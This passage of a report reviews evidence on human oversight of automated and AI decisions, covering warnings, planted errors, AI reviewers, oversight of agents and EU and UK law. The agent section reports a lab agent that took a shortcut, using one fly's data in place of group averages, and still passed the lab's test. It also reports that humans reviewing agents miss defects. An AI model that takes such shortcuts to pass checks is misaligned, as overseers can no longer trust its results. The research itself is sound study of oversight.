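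The form of an explanation can also affect wrong rejections. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of tutoring decisions, written reasons reduced them, but highlighted text had no significant effect.

### Training and warnings

Warnings are easy to give and have some effect. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) asked volunteers to diagnose an invented disease from the colour of most of the cells in a sample. Volunteers could do this easily alone, but the AI advising them made systematic mistakes. They were less inclined to follow wrong advice after reading that the AI was wrong 20% of the time than after reading that it was right 80% of the time, although these mean the same thing. In a second experiment, a general warning about errors and bias made people less likely to adopt the AI's bias themselves.

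The warning did not make the faulty AI safe to use. In a third experiment, people who had the AI's help still made more errors than people who worked alone.

Warning professionals that a system is unreliable has had mixed results. *Automation Bias and Procedural Fairness* (Zerilli, Goñi and Masetti Placci, 2024), a guide for the UK public sector, reports early evidence from simulated trials that warning judges about a risk tool's low accuracy can counteract some automation bias. But *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes research in which clinicians followed wrong advice about chest X-rays even after hearing that the system was unreliable.

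Long experience only partly protects people from being misled by an automated system's mistakes. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists believed that a new AI product had rated the mammograms they were reading. Inexperienced readers rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggested rating was right but only 20% when it was wrong, while very experienced readers went from 82% to 46%.

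Training might work better if staff practised dealing with faults. Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, proposes that hospitals simulate an AI's failures for their staff, much as pilots should rehearse the symptoms of a failing system. Such training could also make staff too wary. Vicente and Matute note that people who see an AI fail early follow it less and can become too reluctant to use a good one.

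### Second reviewers and planted errors

Adding a second reviewer roughly doubles the work of checking, and the evidence that it helps is inconsistent. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) cites one experiment in which pairs missed fewer rare targets and another in which they did not. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) mentions a lawsuit in which invented precedents got past both the lawyer who filed them and the trial court, before an appeal court threw out the resulting order. The trial court may have assumed that the lawyer had looked up the precedents.

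Planted errors address a different problem, which is that people miss more faults when faults are rare. Many airports use software that adds a picture of a gun or bomb to the X-ray image of a bag, then notifies the screener that it was a test. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* explains that this gives screeners regular feedback, which they would otherwise lack because real threats are uncommon. In the United States, screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard have to retrain.

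Becker and colleagues tested whether planted targets also help people find real ones. In one experiment, 32 students searched for a T or an O among similar shapes. Planted targets raised the share of real targets they found from 68.0% to 75.6%, without a significant rise in false alarms. Few remedies have helped people catch more errors without causing more wrong rejections.

The improvement took extra work, with roughly one planted case for every three real ones. It was also limited to the kind of target planted. In a larger experiment, planting only one of the two letters did not help students find the other. A benefits agency that planted false address matches might therefore not help its staff notice wrong incomes, and it cannot plant a kind of fault that nobody has thought of.

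An agency can plant errors to measure what share of wrong outputs its staff catch, even if doing so does not improve anyone's performance. It can seldom get this figure from ordinary records. It could also measure wrong rejections by planting some sound cases that look suspicious. The agency would need a reliable way to remove the planted cases before anyone acted on them.

### Withholding doubtful advice

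Some systems can withhold an output on cases they are likely to get wrong, so that staff see fewer wrong outputs and decide the hard cases unaided. How well this works depends on how accurately the system identifies those cases. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two AI systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same level of reliability, one needed human review of 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. Over 10,000 cases, that is a difference of 960 reviews, which a buyer who compared only accuracy would miss.

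Withholding advice on some decisions also affects how people treat an AI's later advice. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, studied 455 people making financial decisions. For some of them, the AI withheld advice on two of the first six decisions. Among people who considered themselves expert, acceptance of later advice was 53.3% when the AI had withheld advice and 38.2% when it had always given it. Among everyone else, acceptance was 68.1% and 73.4% respectively, a difference that could be due to chance.

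The AI's advice was always sound, and it withheld advice at random, so the experiment cannot show whether withholding advice leads people to catch more errors. If a real system gave a wrong answer after withholding advice, experts who had become more receptive might be more likely to accept it.

### Making overrides easier

Staff may let a doubtful output stand if overriding it means extra paperwork or more blame than accepting it, so a deployer could make overrides quicker and protect the staff who make them. The evidence for this is mostly indirect. Zerilli and colleagues report that people seem to use algorithms more discerningly when they are accountable for their decisions. Staff would have to be accountable for accepting outputs as well as for overriding them, or accepting would still be the safer choice for them.

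For tasks that a system performs much better than people do, they also recommend that the deployer do the opposite and effectively bar staff from changing its outputs. Easier overrides would have made things worse for the used-car participants, and probably for most of the bail judges who overrode their algorithm. But the child-welfare workers in Allegheny County needed their freedom to depart from faulty scores.

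A deployer could protect staff who override the system based on evidence it did not have, such as a payslip or a doctor's letter. Staff would then have little to fear from correcting a clear mistake, but an override based on a hunch would still need a second opinion.

### Using another AI as the checker

An AI reviewer can read every case and does not get tired. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI systems. The worst system caught 30 errors and the best caught 71. All the systems combined caught 93, and the seven they missed were places where Litvak had deleted information. Litvak did not count false alarms, so the combined list may also have included many of them.

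Reviewers catch many more errors when they can consult more evidence. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI model checked drafts that gave three financial figures for each of three companies. It caught a third of the planted errors when it could look up only one of the nine figures, and all of them when it could look up all nine.

AI reviewers can also over-rely on other software. Liu and Gao asked language models to find security flaws in computer code, and gave them notes that appeared to come from an analysis program. Some notes falsely stated that the code contained a necessary safety check. These notes lowered detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points. Notes that falsely reported a missing check did not significantly reduce accuracy, because the models tended to look for the check and find it.

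Telling the models to be sceptical did not reliably help. When a separate step first tested each claim against the code, one model's accuracy under false assurances rose by 12 points, but a second model's gain was smaller and could have been due to chance. An agency that uses AI to check a benefit decision should therefore have it test the original system's claims against the payslips and forms, especially any claim that nothing is wrong.

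When two AI outputs agree, people may check less. Mishra and colleagues gave some participants separate AI assessments of a car's photographs and its specifications. When the two agreed, participants rejected only 25.0% of wrong advice, compared with 37.5% among people who saw just the combined advice. The AI was no more accurate when its assessments agreed. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams in a question-answering contest gave up a right answer for an AI's wrong one 1.7% of the time, but more than 10% of the time when two AIs made the same mistake.

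### Overseeing AI agents

Checking becomes harder when an AI agent carries out a long task by itself. *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh's July 2026 report from the research organisation Data & Society, argues that approval by one person is a poor fit for such systems. The user gives the agent a goal, and the agent decides how to reach it. Someone who approves only the result cannot see whether the agent made a bad assumption or took a shortcut.

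In one reported case, a biology laboratory asked an agent to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. The agent should have calculated an average for each fly and then for the group. Instead, it used one fly to represent them all. That fly happened to be close to the average, so the answer passed the laboratory's test, and researchers found the mistake only when they examined the agent's steps.

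A user who checked every step would lose much of the benefit of using an agent. Passi and Singh cite a system of five agents that exchanged 90 messages, totalling 7,230 words, to answer one geography question. Watching the agents live is even harder, because the user has to spot a problem before the next action.

They argue that a pause button is little use to someone who cannot tell what the agent has done or when to stop it. They therefore recommend that the companies that build agents make the agents' work easier to inspect, and that deployers give reviewers time, training and the authority to stop a task. The fieldwork covers a laboratory where people know what a sound method looks like, so oversight would probably be harder in an ordinary office.

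Better displays have not yet solved the problem. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) designed a screen that listed a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but were no more accurate. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a similar result from a study of 36 people overseeing a coding agent. They were confident, but missed defects because they ran only generic checks.

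### What the law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, disregard the output and stop the system. Two competent people must also separately confirm a match from remote biometric identification, such as face recognition from a distance, before a deployer acts on it. The law can exempt police and border authorities from this two-person check.

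These duties do not apply yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as welfare and policing, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The National Law Review reported the new dates that month. Vicente and Matute point out that the legislation does not define adequate supervision or specify the skills an overseer needs.

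Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing, with some exceptions. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice broadened this rule in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, by holding that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score. A company therefore cannot avoid the rule just by having a bank employee sign the refusal.

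The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows more automation than earlier law did. Software alone can now make most significant decisions, provided that people can get information about the decision, contest it and obtain human intervention. Stricter limits remain for decisions based on sensitive data, such as health records. The act treats a decision as solely automated if no human is meaningfully involved, and in judging this, organisations must consider how far the decision relies on profiling.

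UK officials are also bound by older rules of public law. Zerilli and colleagues argue that an official who follows an algorithm without thinking probably breaks the rule against "fettering" discretion, which means refusing to consider the case in hand. For some tasks, they also recommend barring staff from overriding a better system. A public body that did this might break the same rule unless the law allowed it to automate that part of the decision.

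### Whether oversight rules do more harm than good

Ben Green examined 41 policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Green argued that people cannot do the job these policies give them, so the policies create a false sense of security. This makes it easier for governments to adopt flawed systems and for agencies and vendors to blame the operator when something goes wrong. Green wanted agencies to show that an algorithm was suitable, and that evidence supported the planned oversight, before adopting it. The public would then review the agency's case.

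Htin similarly criticizes laws that require a person to be present without ensuring that the person can do anything useful. Htin would keep human oversight but also legally require deployers to design the work around what people can do, developers to show that their systems are robust, and both to monitor and report failures.

Defenders of oversight accept much of this criticism. Gaube, Langer and colleagues agree in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control and give people responsibility without the power to prevent harm. They propose spreading the work across several layers. One person might correct individual outputs, another might look for patterns across thousands of cases, and a compliance officer might order the developer to retrain the model. They would judge the arrangement by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe.

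The remaining disagreement is largely about what should happen before that evidence exists. Green's proposal would make the agency wait, whereas Article 14 lets a deployer go ahead with oversight that nobody has tested on the system's real errors. The experiments support Green's proposal, since several plausible measures did little or nothing to help people catch errors. But removing the requirement for a human reviewer without adding Green's test would leave people as exposed as the claimants whom Michigan's software accused of fraud.

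### Repairing the system or improving the check

In Jabbour and colleagues' experiment, clinicians were 14.2 percentage points more accurate with the standard model than with the biased one. Explanations made no significant difference. A hospital using a biased model would gain far more from replacing it than from adding explanations.

A repair also keeps working without further effort from staff. Once a county corrects a faulty database query, the correction improves every later score. A 30-second wait, by contrast, adds about 83 hours of staff time for every 10,000 cases for as long as the agency uses it. Most tests of ways to improve checking have lasted a single session, so it is unclear whether people would still be attentive after six months.

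When software finds errors for people to correct, the finding and the correcting matter equally. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated this for food benefits in the United States. When the AI flagged 60% of detectable errors and staff corrected 80% of those, 17 jurisdictions met the target for payment errors. The number was also 17 when the AI flagged 80% and staff corrected 60%. Adding ordinary review of unflagged cases raised the number to 25 in the first scenario and 24 in the second. These are simulated results, and real staff might correct fewer errors as false flags increased.

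Repair also has limits, because an agency must first know that a fault exists. Jabbour and colleagues knew their model was biased because they had made it so, but Arkansas found the errors in its care algorithm only after a lawsuit. Repair also cannot fully prevent some wrong outputs, such as a face match to an innocent lookalike. An agency therefore needs some form of checking, both to deal with those cases and to find the faults it should fix.

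For that second purpose, staff do not have to check every case. They could investigate a random sample each month, without seeing what the system had decided, and report any pattern of errors to someone with the authority to change the software.
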